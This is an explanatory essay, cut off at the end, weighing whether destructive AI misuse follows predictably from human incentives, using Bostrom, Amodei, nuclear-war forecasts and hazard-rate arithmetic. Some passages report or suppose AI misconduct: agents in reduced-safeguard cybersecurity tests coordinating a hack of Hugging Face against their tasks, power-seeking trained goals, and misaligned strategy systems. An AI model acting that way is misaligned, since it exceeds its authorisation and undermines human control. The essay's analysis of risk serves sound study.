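# Is Destructive Misuse of AI a Predictable Result of Human Incentives or an Open Question?

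## The question and whose incentives are meant

Destructive misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of an AI system by people who intend serious physical or economic harm, or who accept such harm in pursuit of another goal. The usual examples are attacks on computer networks, biological and chemical weapons, and the seizure of political power. Two features of AI make its misuse harder to prevent than the misuse of nuclear material, for example. One system can serve so many purposes that nobody can list the harmful ones in advance. The system is also software, so people can copy it, and investigators may struggle to trace a harmful act to whoever ran it.

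Writers on this question agree that some people will use AI to do harm. They disagree about misuse on a scale that would kill a great many people or cripple an economy. Some think human nature and the situations people face will lead to it, and that only the date is uncertain. Others think it depends on laws, on how companies build their products, and on decisions that could still go either way.

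### Two claims and the ground between them

The claim that misuse is predictable is strongest as a conditional. If AI gives a large number of people a cheap and easy way to cause mass destruction, a few of them will use it, because human motives vary widely. Competition gives companies and states a reason to release the technology before it is secure, and governments can neither monitor everyone nor enforce rules on one another. Under these conditions, a catastrophe becomes close to certain given enough years. The argument does not require most people to be wicked, or anyone to know who the culprit will be.

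People who hold the strongest version of the opposing view accept that dangerous people exist but deny that this settles the question. A person with a grudge still needs an AI product that will help and suppliers who ask no questions, and has to escape the notice of the police. A state that wants an advantage has to consider treaties and retaliation. People can change how these obstacles work, so the likelihood of disaster can also change, and it has to be investigated rather than derived from a theory of human nature.

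Few authors hold without qualification that destructive misuse of AI is a predictable result of human incentives, or that it is an open question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, comes close to the first view at one point in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and writes that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Yet in the same essay he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, says he would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, and considers humanity's odds good if people act decisively. Most of what he writes about misuse concerns countermeasures, which also suggests that he doesn't think the outcome is fixed.

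*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, presents the most careful version of the pessimistic idea but does not assert that it is true. The hypothesis, which concerns technology in general, is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have only a limited capacity to prevent crimes, the world has only a limited capacity to solve global problems jointly, and actors have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Those actors include what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population,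 or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom calls the truth of this hypothesis "an open question", but adds that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He also notes that the hypothesis does not imply doom, because it contains an "unless" condition.

Someone who believes that institutions decide the outcome can accept Bostrom's conditional, because its "unless" leaves room for institutions to prevent the disaster. The dispute is over how much would have to change, and whether people would change it in time. Bostrom has in mind policing and global governance of a kind with no historical precedent. Amodei would begin with safeguards inside the models and laws that require companies to be open about risks, and would add stricter rules as the evidence gets stronger. If such ordinary measures are enough, the prediction of disaster fails.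 If only unprecedented measures would work, and the incentives that create the danger also stop governments from adopting them, then the first claim still holds almost entirely.

### Motive, incentive and ability

Motives, abilities and incentives are easy to confuse in this debate. A motive is what a particular person or group wants. Ability is what they could bring about if they tried. A human incentive is a feature of someone's situation, such as gain, fear, rivalry or likely punishment, that makes an act more or less attractive to them.

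Amodei builds his case on the first two. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that so far people with one have tended to lack the other. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers in large numbers. He fears that AI gives the specialist's skill to people who have the motive but lack the discipline. On this account, AI increases people's ability to kill without changing what they want or how much their situation rewards murder.

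Incentives differ from motives. Two people with the same motive may act differently because one of them faces prison, and a large enough reward may lead people with different motives to do the same thing. This second effect makes incentives useful for prediction, because an observer who knows the situation does not need to know much about the person.

Bostrom draws the same distinction in his classification of vulnerabilities. In the scenario he calls "easy nukes", a hugely destructive weapon becomes so simple to make that individuals can build it. The danger comes from the spread of ability, since only people with very unusual values would use such a weapon when doing so would leave them much worse off. In "safe first strike", a few powerful states already have the weapons, and technology changes so that whoever attacks first survives. Fear can then push even a leader with ordinary motives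 to attack. In "worse global warming", no single actor can do catastrophic damage, but a great many people each do a little, for money or convenience, and the total is a disaster. Bostrom remarks that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to do it. They are alarming because in some situations normal people would choose to do it.

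His scenarios also help to separate three sorts of human actor who all fall under the definition of destructive misuse.

Someone may want destruction for its own sake, out of hatred, delusion or nihilism. Incentives have little influence on such a person. A long prison sentence, for example, does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The practical remedies therefore mostly limit what the person can learn, buy or get an AI system to do.

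Some actors may use destruction only as a means to another end. An extortionist wants money, a government that strikes first may want safety, and a faction that turns AI weapons on its opponents wants power. All of them might accept an easier or less dangerous route to the same end, so deterrence and bargaining could influence them. Amodei says he is probably substantially more worried about established actors using AI to seize power than about individuals and small groups bent on destruction. The misusers who worry him most are therefore probably people whose conduct responds to circumstances.

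The last sort of actor does not want harm but accepts it as a by-product. Bostrom's example is an altered history of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Suppose careful calculation had left a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and the oceans, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have liked everyone to wait, but they would have feared that Germany might not. Bostrom thinks they might have judged the test worth the risk, even though everyone feared the outcome.

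The claim that human incentives make destructive misuse predictable therefore means different things for different actors. For people who seek destruction for its own sake, it depends mostly on how many of them exist and how far the ability to cause destruction will spread, and only a little on incentives. It is a claim about incentives when applied to the extortionist, the frightened government and the hurried laboratory, and whoever makes it has to show that the pressure on them is strong and that nobody can relieve it.

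### Human and machine incentives

With AI, unlike older technologies, the harmful act might also originate in the system itself. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and training can leave behind tendencies that nobody chose. Here, a machine incentive is a reason for harmful action that comes from those trained goals and not from a user's wishes.

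Müller, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, sets out the standard argument for danger from this side in two premises. The first is that AI may become so intelligent that humans lose control of it. The second is that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have decent aims. A further step explains why so many different goals should lead to trouble. Developers train a system on a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to designing drugs, and having more power and resources helps with nearly all of them. The system may then learn a general tendency to gain power, or a habit of reasoning that power is a means to its goals, and keep it after training.

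Amodei thinks defenders of this last argument mistake a vague story about high-level incentives for a proof. One hidden assumption, in his view, is that an AI model pursues a single coherent goal with perfect consistency. Researchers at Anthropic find that models instead absorb a range of humanlike motivations from their training text. He accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these behaviours will be both persistent and destructive, which is enough to create a real risk.

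A sceptic could say that Amodei's objection to predictions from general considerations also applies to his own remark that sooner or later someone will do it. But the long record of human violence is evidence of how people's motives vary, and Amodei can point to real attackers when he says that capable people with murderous aims exist but are rare. There is no comparable record for machines far more capable than the present ones. The prediction about people therefore starts from better evidence about motives, though the step from motives to catastrophe still needs a separate argument.

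Amodei begins his discussion of misuse by asking readers to suppose that engineers have completely solved the problem of AI systems rebelling. He imagines the systems as a whole country of geniuses in a datacentre who do what people want, and whom individuals and organizations around the world can rent. He compares this country to one populated by mercenaries, who carry out with great skill whatever their customers intend, and those intentions vary as widely as the customers do.

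Obedient AI could remove an existing protection against autocrats. They now depend on people to carry out their orders, and Amodei notes that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. A perfectly obedient machine would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as a soldier might.

The word "obey" needs qualifying, because an AI system that refuses to help with a biological weapon is disobeying its user. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests absolutely, and runs a separate filter to catch what the training misses. Measures like these move the decision from the user to the developer, which is also a human organization with incentives, such as keeping up with competitors. Solving the problem of control would make machines follow human decisions, but it would still leave open whose decisions they follow and what those people have reason to decide.

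One can therefore worry about human misuse of AI while thinking the danger from the machines themselves is small. A Noema essay takes roughly this position, treating mass death through misuse as a real possibility and human extinction by rogue AI as unlikely. It argues that even if AI came to exceed humans at almost every mental task, any path from there to extinction would pass several checkpoints at which people could see the danger growing and give it priority. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) includes an argument from checkpoints for intervention among three common sceptical arguments. The checkpoint argument is less reassuring about misuse, because a warning sign helps when everyone who sees it wants to stop, and the first person to see it may be the one misusing the AI.

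### Accident, misuse and structure

Policy writers often divide the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically or maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division is incomplete. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the tool or the machine fails, even though the chain of causes is often much longer. The remedies therefore focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines, punishments and better engineering.

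Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose adding a structural perspective to the accident and misuse perspectives. It considers how a technology shapes the situation in which people act, and how that situation shapes what people do with the technology. Their historical example is the disputed argument that European railways contributed to the outbreak of the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. An analyst can look for structural risk by asking whether the danger would have been about the same if one person had behaved better. If so, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

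Their most instructive case is a self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive braking system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. None of them wanted anyone to die, so it is accurate to call the crash an accident, but that label leaves out the pressures on the engineers, which anyone trying to prevent another crash would need to understand.

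The case shows ordinary incentives (careers, market position) producing a death without malice, much as one would expect from the first claim. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also say that legislatures, agencies and courts often change such incentives within a country, where the main obstacle tends to be that regulators lack money and expertise. Changing incentives between countries is harder because no authority stands above them.

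A later online post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, is blunter (x-risk is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). It argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world. According to the post, almost nobody wants to do that, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. The post predicts that, without regulation, reckless deployment will be the default for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders.

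Several readers defended the old words. One pointed out that people do assign blame for accidents, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and that, if anything, "structural" sounds as though no particular person did wrong. Another insisted on distinguishing an AI that kills everyone when the people who switched it on wanted that from one that does so when they did not, since newcomers tend to assume the former. These are fair reasons to keep the two words, but not to treat them as an exhaustive list. Whether someone intended a harm is a separate matter from whether their situation rewarded the act that caused it, so a scheme that records only intention will miss cases where the harm was a by-product of a rewarded act.

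Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a thought experiment that is even harder to classify. She sorts disasters by whose wishes the outcome satisfies. In misuse, the people involved wanted it; in misalignment, the AI wanted it and its makers did not; in an accident, nobody in power wanted it. In the thought experiment, Bob, a business owner, is considering buying an AI system to plan his company's strategy. The system would make the difference between thriving and struggling. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, just as firms run petrol vehicles even when their staff believe that climate change will be a catastrophe in a few centuries. The systems turn out to pursue the nominal success of certain companies, and they eventually devote all the resources of the universe to a host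 of flourishing twenty-first-century businesses.

This disaster is hard to classify. The machines' values win out, which suggests misalignment. Bob knowingly chose his profits over the human future, which sounds like misuse. And whoever let Bob decide, perhaps the system's makers or the legislators, may have done so by mistake. Grace says the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and she regards this as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

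Under the definition at the start of this section, Bob commits destructive misuse if he really expects the result and accepts it for the sake of his success. But his choice hardly affects the outcome. If he had declined, the other owners would still have bought their systems and the universe would have filled with someone else's shops, so the risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard. Bob's purchase is also highly predictable, but his incentives do not explain why the law allowed the sale or why the makers sold systems with such goals. Grace stipulates both. Her story shows that the categories overlap, but not how likely such an economy is.

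Human and machine incentives can also make each other worse more directly. Someone who adapts an AI system for a cyberattack is training or directing it towards aggressive ends, and the system might acquire a general tendency to infect new machines and copy itself, spreading damage well past the intended target. People who misuse AI are also likely to be careless, and may skip precautions that a responsible developer would take. Both mechanisms are plausible conjectures about future systems. If they are right, even a complete technical method for keeping AI under control would work only where people used it.

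Unlike deliberate misuse, a recent incident involved harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents from the developer OpenAI coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as contrary to the goals of their tasks. But people had chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and had decided how much access the agents got and how fast the work went.

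## What it would mean for misuse to be predictable

Someone who knew before July 2026 that OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards might have called a break-in predictable. They could have meant that a break-in was certain, or that one was likely within the year. They could also have meant that a few of many such tests would go wrong, though nobody could say which, or only that a break-in was likely for as long as OpenAI kept testing that way. Predictions of destructive misuse are ambiguous in the same way, and each meaning needs different evidence.

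### Four meanings of "predictable"

An event is certain if no decision or luck could prevent it. Hardly anything people do is predictable in this sense, and a single credible scenario in which the catastrophe never happens is enough to refute the claim that it is certain.

A weaker claim gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, for instance a one in seven chance within the next ten years. Without a date, a prediction that something will happen can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time.

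Some events are regular in the aggregate though nobody can foresee the single case. A statistician can estimate how many murders or suicides a large country will record next year without knowing who will die. Bostrom reasons about mass destruction in this way. If any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, he writes, then it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that some people would do it once it became easy. (The law of large numbers is the theorem that averages over many independent cases settle close to their expected value.)

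That reasoning depends heavily on how many people have the ability. Suppose that each person able to carry out an attack has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. If ten million people are able, there would be about ten attacks a year on average, and a year without any would be very unlikely. If only a hundred thousand are able, there would be about one attack a decade on average, and roughly nine years in ten would have none. Human nature is the same in both cases. Rates of murder and suicide also differ between countries and change over decades, so a steady total reflects people's circumstances as well as their character.

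Finally, some events are likely only as long as present conditions persist. A doctor may tell a heavy smoker that the habit will probably kill him. If he quits and lives to ninety, the doctor was not wrong, because the prediction assumed he would keep smoking.

### What the well-known predictions claim

The best-known predictions of this kind concern nuclear weapons, and most of them combine several of these meanings. In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, claimed to know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. That claim is about the aggregate, but he also made a conditional prediction with dates. If the powers reached no agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have bombs within six years at most, and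 some of those bombs would go off within ten. With an agreement, he saw only "a finite risk".

Later accounts omit Snow's condition. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2022) reports that Snow concluded nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty, although Snow's prediction was that some bombs would explode, which need not mean a war. Jimmy Carter's warning has also been quoted in a stronger form. In his *Farewell Address to the Nation* as American president in 1981, he said that as arsenals grew and more governments acquired them, "it may only be a matter of time" before madness, desperation, greed or miscalculation let the weapons loose. Humphry (1982) quotes him as saying that it "is now only a matter of time". Carter's original gives no date and includes "may", so it claims very little about when the disaster would come or how likely it was.

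Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, offered a fuller argument in *Nuclear War* in the 1980s. He lists events that have a small chance of starting a nuclear war on any given day, such as a regional war that draws in the superpowers, a missile that strays off course, or a person with access to the weapons who drinks. American warning systems alone produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He concludes that these chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century, and adds that the world cannot continue on its present course forever. His prediction therefore covers a stated period and assumes that the world does not change course.

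Amodei's "sooner or later" is also conditional on malicious people having an easy way to kill millions. He is more cautious when he returns to the point, adding up the chances across millions of people and a few years and concluding that there is "a serious risk of a major attack". This is a dated forecast with a vague probability.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis as a conditional claim

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the clearest example of a prediction that holds only while certain conditions persist. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. He attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, since he doesn't think humanity has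 been especially careful.

"By default" refers to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which policing and global governance are limited and motives vary widely. He counts policing as limited unless states can make it virtually impossible for individuals and small groups to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. He counts global governance as limited unless some reliable mechanism can solve problems that need worldwide coordination, even when states see vital security interests at stake.

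Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a world government. He thinks the death of 15 per cent of humanity would be enough.

Bostrom names four ways people could in principle escape disaster even if the hypothesis is true: restrict technological development, narrow the range of human motives, or establish either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. He also notes that a vulnerability can be temporary, since someone might later develop an affordable protection against the dangerous technology, though for some weapons no protection may be possible.

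In Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis, devastation follows unless civilization "sufficiently exits" the default condition. One weakness is the word "sufficiently". If a dangerous technology arrived and nothing terrible happened, a defender could always reply that civilization must have exited sufficiently, so no outcome could count against the hypothesis. Bostrom's looser wording avoids this by requiring policing or governance of a historically unprecedented degree. Under that wording, the hypothesis would lose support if ordinary licensing, product safeguards and police work contained a technology that looked like a black ball, although a later technology might still prove to be one.

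### The arithmetic of "sooner or later"

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. To avoid a catastrophe for n years, the world has to get through every one of them, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. Take a hazard of 1.5 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If it never changes, the total comes to about 14 per cent after ten years and 78 per cent after a hundred, and it approaches certainty as the years go on.

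Hellman illustrates the same point with Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month, but the extra chambers only delay the death. He therefore argues that cutting the world's nuclear weapons from 50,000 to 25,000 would not change the outcome.

He is right if the hazard drops once and then stays at its new level, but the result is different if it keeps dropping. Suppose the 1.5 per cent hazard halves at the start of every new decade. The first decade is ten years at the original level, the second is equivalent to five, the third to two and a half, and so on, which add up to twenty. The total risk over an endless future is therefore the same as over twenty years at the starting rate, or about 26 per cent. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a paper on how something might last indefinitely, uses the same idea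 of a finite number of "years at risk". In a version Nye quotes from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and each year's chance is 80 per cent of the last, so the total for all time is 5 per cent.

| Period | Hazard stays at 1.5% a year | Hazard halves every decade | Hazard is either 3% or zero, each equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
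| 10 years | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| 20 years | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| 50 years | 53% | 25% | 39% |
| 100 years | 78% | 26% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 26% | 50% |

The last column describes an observer who doesn't know the true hazard. The hazard averages 1.5 per cent at the start, as in the other two columns, but each quiet year makes the lower rate more credible. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) gives the general rule that a mixture of constant hazards produces an overall rate that falls with time. Here the rate falls because the observer has learned about the world, which may be no safer than before. Treating a best guess of 1.5 per cent as a known constant and compounding it over a century therefore overstates the danger.

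Catastrophe is eventually certain only if the yearly hazards add up to a sum that grows without limit. The same requirement appears in the statistics of lifespans, where *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) notes that if the accumulated hazard stays finite, there is a positive probability that the event never happens, sometimes called the cure fraction. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) sets out assumptions that would make the sum diverge, namely that whatever drives the hazard never runs out and nothing can negate it. These assumptions are natural for ageing, but applied to misuse they would mean that no law, safeguard or defensive technology ever reduces the danger fast enough to keep the sum finite.

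Even if the yearly hazards add up without limit, that may mean little in practice. If the hazard were 1.5 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, catastrophe would be certain eventually, but it would take more than ten billion billion years for the chance that it had happened to reach one half.

Nye also objects to the coin-tossing picture because one coin toss doesn't affect the next, whereas human interactions are more like loaded dice, in which one throw changes the odds of the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. But one event can also make the next more likely. Bostrom suggests that mass destruction would become a more salient option everywhere after one such attack, so a first success could raise the hazard by inspiring imitators. A defender of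 the constant rate could add that a flat average is the least arbitrary guess, since nobody can foresee the next crisis. That is a fair reason to use the average for the next decade or two, but a poor reason to extend it over centuries, because the conclusion that disaster is certain comes entirely from the extension.

Theory gives some reason to expect hazards to fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models how technological development affects the risk of catastrophe. It points out that halting development is not safe once any risky technology exists, and that further development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. The second effect depends on a planner who weighs safety against consumption on everyone's behalf. A semi-anarchic world has no such planner, so the model shows that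 hazards can fall if someone makes the right choices, but not whether competing states and companies would make them.

Motives alone cannot establish that misuse is eventually certain, because the chance of a catastrophe in any year also depends on how many would-be attackers have the means, how many the police catch, and how well defences hold. Someone who says misuse will happen "sooner or later" is predicting that institutions will never improve these barriers enough to prevent it.

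### What an open question could be

The opposing claim, that destructive misuse is an open empirical question, is no more precise. It can mean that nobody knows the answer yet but somebody could measure it. For example, researchers can measure how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task by comparing people who have the help with people who don't. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

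Other questions have an answer that nobody can measure before the event, such as the yearly chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Hellman discusses this problem with Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, in *An existential discussion* (2021). Cerf prefers a qualitative analysis of the risk of nuclear war. Hellman defends numbers, but he concedes that nobody can tell a risk of 1 per cent a year from one of 2 per cent. A short calculation supports this. Eighty years without a nuclear war had about a 45 per cent chance if the yearly risk was 1 per cent and about a 20 per cent chance if it was 2 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure only weakly. The public has had capable chatbots for about four years, which provides much weaker evidence. Four years without a catastrophe are 94 per cent likely at a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent and over 99 per cent likely at 0.15 per cent.

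Hellman argues elsewhere, though, that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still guide decisions. He thinks a yearly chance of one in a hundred million that deterrence fails would be acceptable because it is comparable to the chance of an asteroid impact that causes extinction. At 1 per cent a year, a child born now would more likely than not see a nuclear war within a natural lifespan. Someone can therefore call the question open, because nobody can settle the exact figure, and still think the danger is clearly too high.

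A question can also be open because the answer depends on choices that people have not yet made. Better measurement can't settle whether AI companies will still be paying for weapons filters in ten years. Researchers can only make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some condition holds, such as a law that requires the filters. People who say that institutions decide the outcome mostly need the question to be open in this sense, but they often give evidence that it is open in another. Uncertainty about the size of a risk does not show that anyone can change it, and people may be able to change a risk whose size they know well.

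### Warnings that defeat themselves

Choices are even harder to predict when the prediction influences them. Snow wanted scientists to press for an agreement on nuclear tests, so he told them that disaster was certain without one. Hellman calls the inevitability of a third world war "on our current path" a proof, with the corollary that people must build a world in which war is unthinkable. If such a warning works, people prevent the disaster, and the prediction then looks mistaken.

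Such a warning is hard to score afterwards. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the danger may never have existed, prevention may have worked, or the world may have been lucky, and the record looks the same in each case. Snow's condition makes scoring even harder. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear testing everywhere except underground, and whether his prediction was ever tested depends partly on whether that partial ban counts as the agreement he demanded.

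A decade can pass without a catastrophe through luck alone, even when the risk is substantial. A forecast that gives a catastrophe a 14 per cent chance in ten years implies an 86 per cent chance of a quiet decade, even with no prevention. A forecast of 1 per cent implies a 99 per cent chance, so a quiet decade would favour the lower forecast only very slightly.

Forecasters can also use self-defeat as an excuse, claiming that their warning averted a disaster that never happened. To believe them, we would need evidence that people took preventive steps in response to the warning and that these steps plausibly reduced the hazard enough to prevent the disaster. Forecasters can help by stating in advance their condition, their date and earlier signs to look for. Snow did some of this when he predicted which states would acquire bombs and how soon, which readers could check before any bomb exploded.

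A warning may also increase the danger. Nye notes that some people used the argument that nuclear war is mathematically inevitable to press for unilateral nuclear disarmament. He believes such disarmament could embolden aggressors and make war more likely.

### When the two claims conflict

If "predictable" means certain no matter what anyone does, the claim that misuse is predictable contradicts the view that institutions decide the outcome. If it means likely under present conditions, both can be true. Catastrophic misuse could be very probable in a world with cheap, unrestricted access to dangerous capabilities, even if it is still undecided whether the world will be like that.

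People may still disagree about how large the hazard is now, with institutions as they are, and about whether it will fall. Better measurement of uplift or of attackers' behaviour could narrow the first disagreement. The second matters more over longer periods. Two people who both put the current hazard at 1.5 per cent a year will give the same 14 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the next decade. If one expects the hazard to stay there and the other expects it to halve after each decade, their figures for the century are 78 and 26 per cent, even if they agree about how many people would like to commit mass murder.

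## The argument that someone will eventually want to do it

The worry that technology will arm a few hostile people is older than modern AI. Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out in *Why the future doesn't need us* that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to require large facilities. He thought that misusing genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would take only knowledge. He had in mind Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a former mathematician whose home-made bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

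Bostrom put the worry in general form in 2019. Amodei, who read Joy's essay when it came out and still finds it too pessimistic, applied it to AI in January 2026. Their combined argument has five premises:

1. In any large population, a few people want mass destruction.
2. Until now, the ability to cause it has belonged mostly to people who do not want it.
3. AI spreads that ability to many others, including the few who do.
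4. Some of the people who then have both the wish and the ability will try.
5. Nobody will stop all of them.

If all five premises are true, and stay true for long enough, a catastrophe follows. The weak point is the word "some", because a small fraction of a small group can be less than one person.

### Easy nukes and bio-doom

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, some metal and a battery.

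In Bostrom's story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. The government closes university departments, the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger is, and a few of them work it out. Scientists in other countries discover it for themselves. After several cities are destroyed, governments might be willing to ban glass, but old panes and fragments would remain for years. Nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what would happen destroy many more cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, a police state then restores some order with informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear bombs until nobody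 has the means to build another.

Bostrom calls a situation like this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely. An attack that does more damage can be harder to carry out and still create this vulnerability. If one person could make a hydrogen bomb in an afternoon, hundreds of attackers might each destroy a city, though none could end civilization alone. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to produce one small, bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts this case would qualify.

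He then supposes that five people working for a year could instead make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. In this variant, "moderately easy bio-doom", one successful group is enough to bring down civilization, and he thinks this would probably happen within a few years.

Bio-doom is much closer than easy nukes to what people fear from AI. The nuclear scenario requires hundreds of willing attackers but hardly any skill or patience. The biological one requires a single group, whose members must find each other, agree on mass murder, work on it for a year and keep quiet. Both scenarios also depend on the dangerous technology existing and nobody having a defence against it. These scenarios show why that would be so bad, but not whether AI will bring it about.

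### The arithmetic of rare people

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000. The other numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 8,000 are able to carry out a catastrophic attack of some kind, which leaves 80 people. Suppose that 1 per cent of those choose this method over a gun, a bomb or nothing at all, and that 10 per cent of the people who choose it carry it through. The expected number of successful attacks is

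8,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.08

If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7 per cent. If AI raises the share who are able to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, including people's motives, the expected number of successes rises to 4 and the chance of at least one rises to 98 per cent.

But the result is just as sensitive to the other fractions. The table shows the chance of at least one success for three guesses about what fraction of the people able to do it would choose this method, if 10 per cent of those who choose it still carry it through.

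| Share of the 8,000 who are able | 0.01% choose it | 1% choose it | 10% choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 98% | Almost 100% |

If only one in ten thousand people able to use the method would choose it, the catastrophe remains unlikely even after AI has given half of the residual the means. Nobody has measured that fraction or the size of the residual. The researcher Luca Righetti has tried to estimate how many people would make an attempt. Bostrom suggests one in a million as a plausible size for the residual but cites no survey or count.

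The fractions also need to describe the right people. The share who are able has to be measured among the 8,000, and it may be much lower there than among the public if people who want to commit mass murder tend to be less capable than others. All the figures must cover a definite period, because 0.08 successful attacks in a year is far more alarming than 0.08 in a century.

### How many people want mass destruction

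At least a few people clearly want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. His appeal to the law of large numbers is a general reason to expect more such people.

We can't infer from that reasoning what fraction of people would be willing. If it were one in a hundred billion, probably no such person would be alive. Bostrom notes that malicious hackers already show many of the motives he has in mind, such as extortion, ideology and curiosity, but he concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to break into a computer. We therefore can't estimate the size of the residual by counting hackers.

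The group of people who would want to destroy humanity seems smaller when we consider what particular kinds of people want. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) argues that most terrorists would not do it deliberately, because they need survivors to achieve their goals. The Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by ending global society, and the Islamic State could not rule a Middle East where everyone was dead. Most governments are in the same position. A North Korean leader who wants to keep control of territory has a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war that would ruin the world's harvests.

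Torres then lists people to whom this reasoning doesn't apply:

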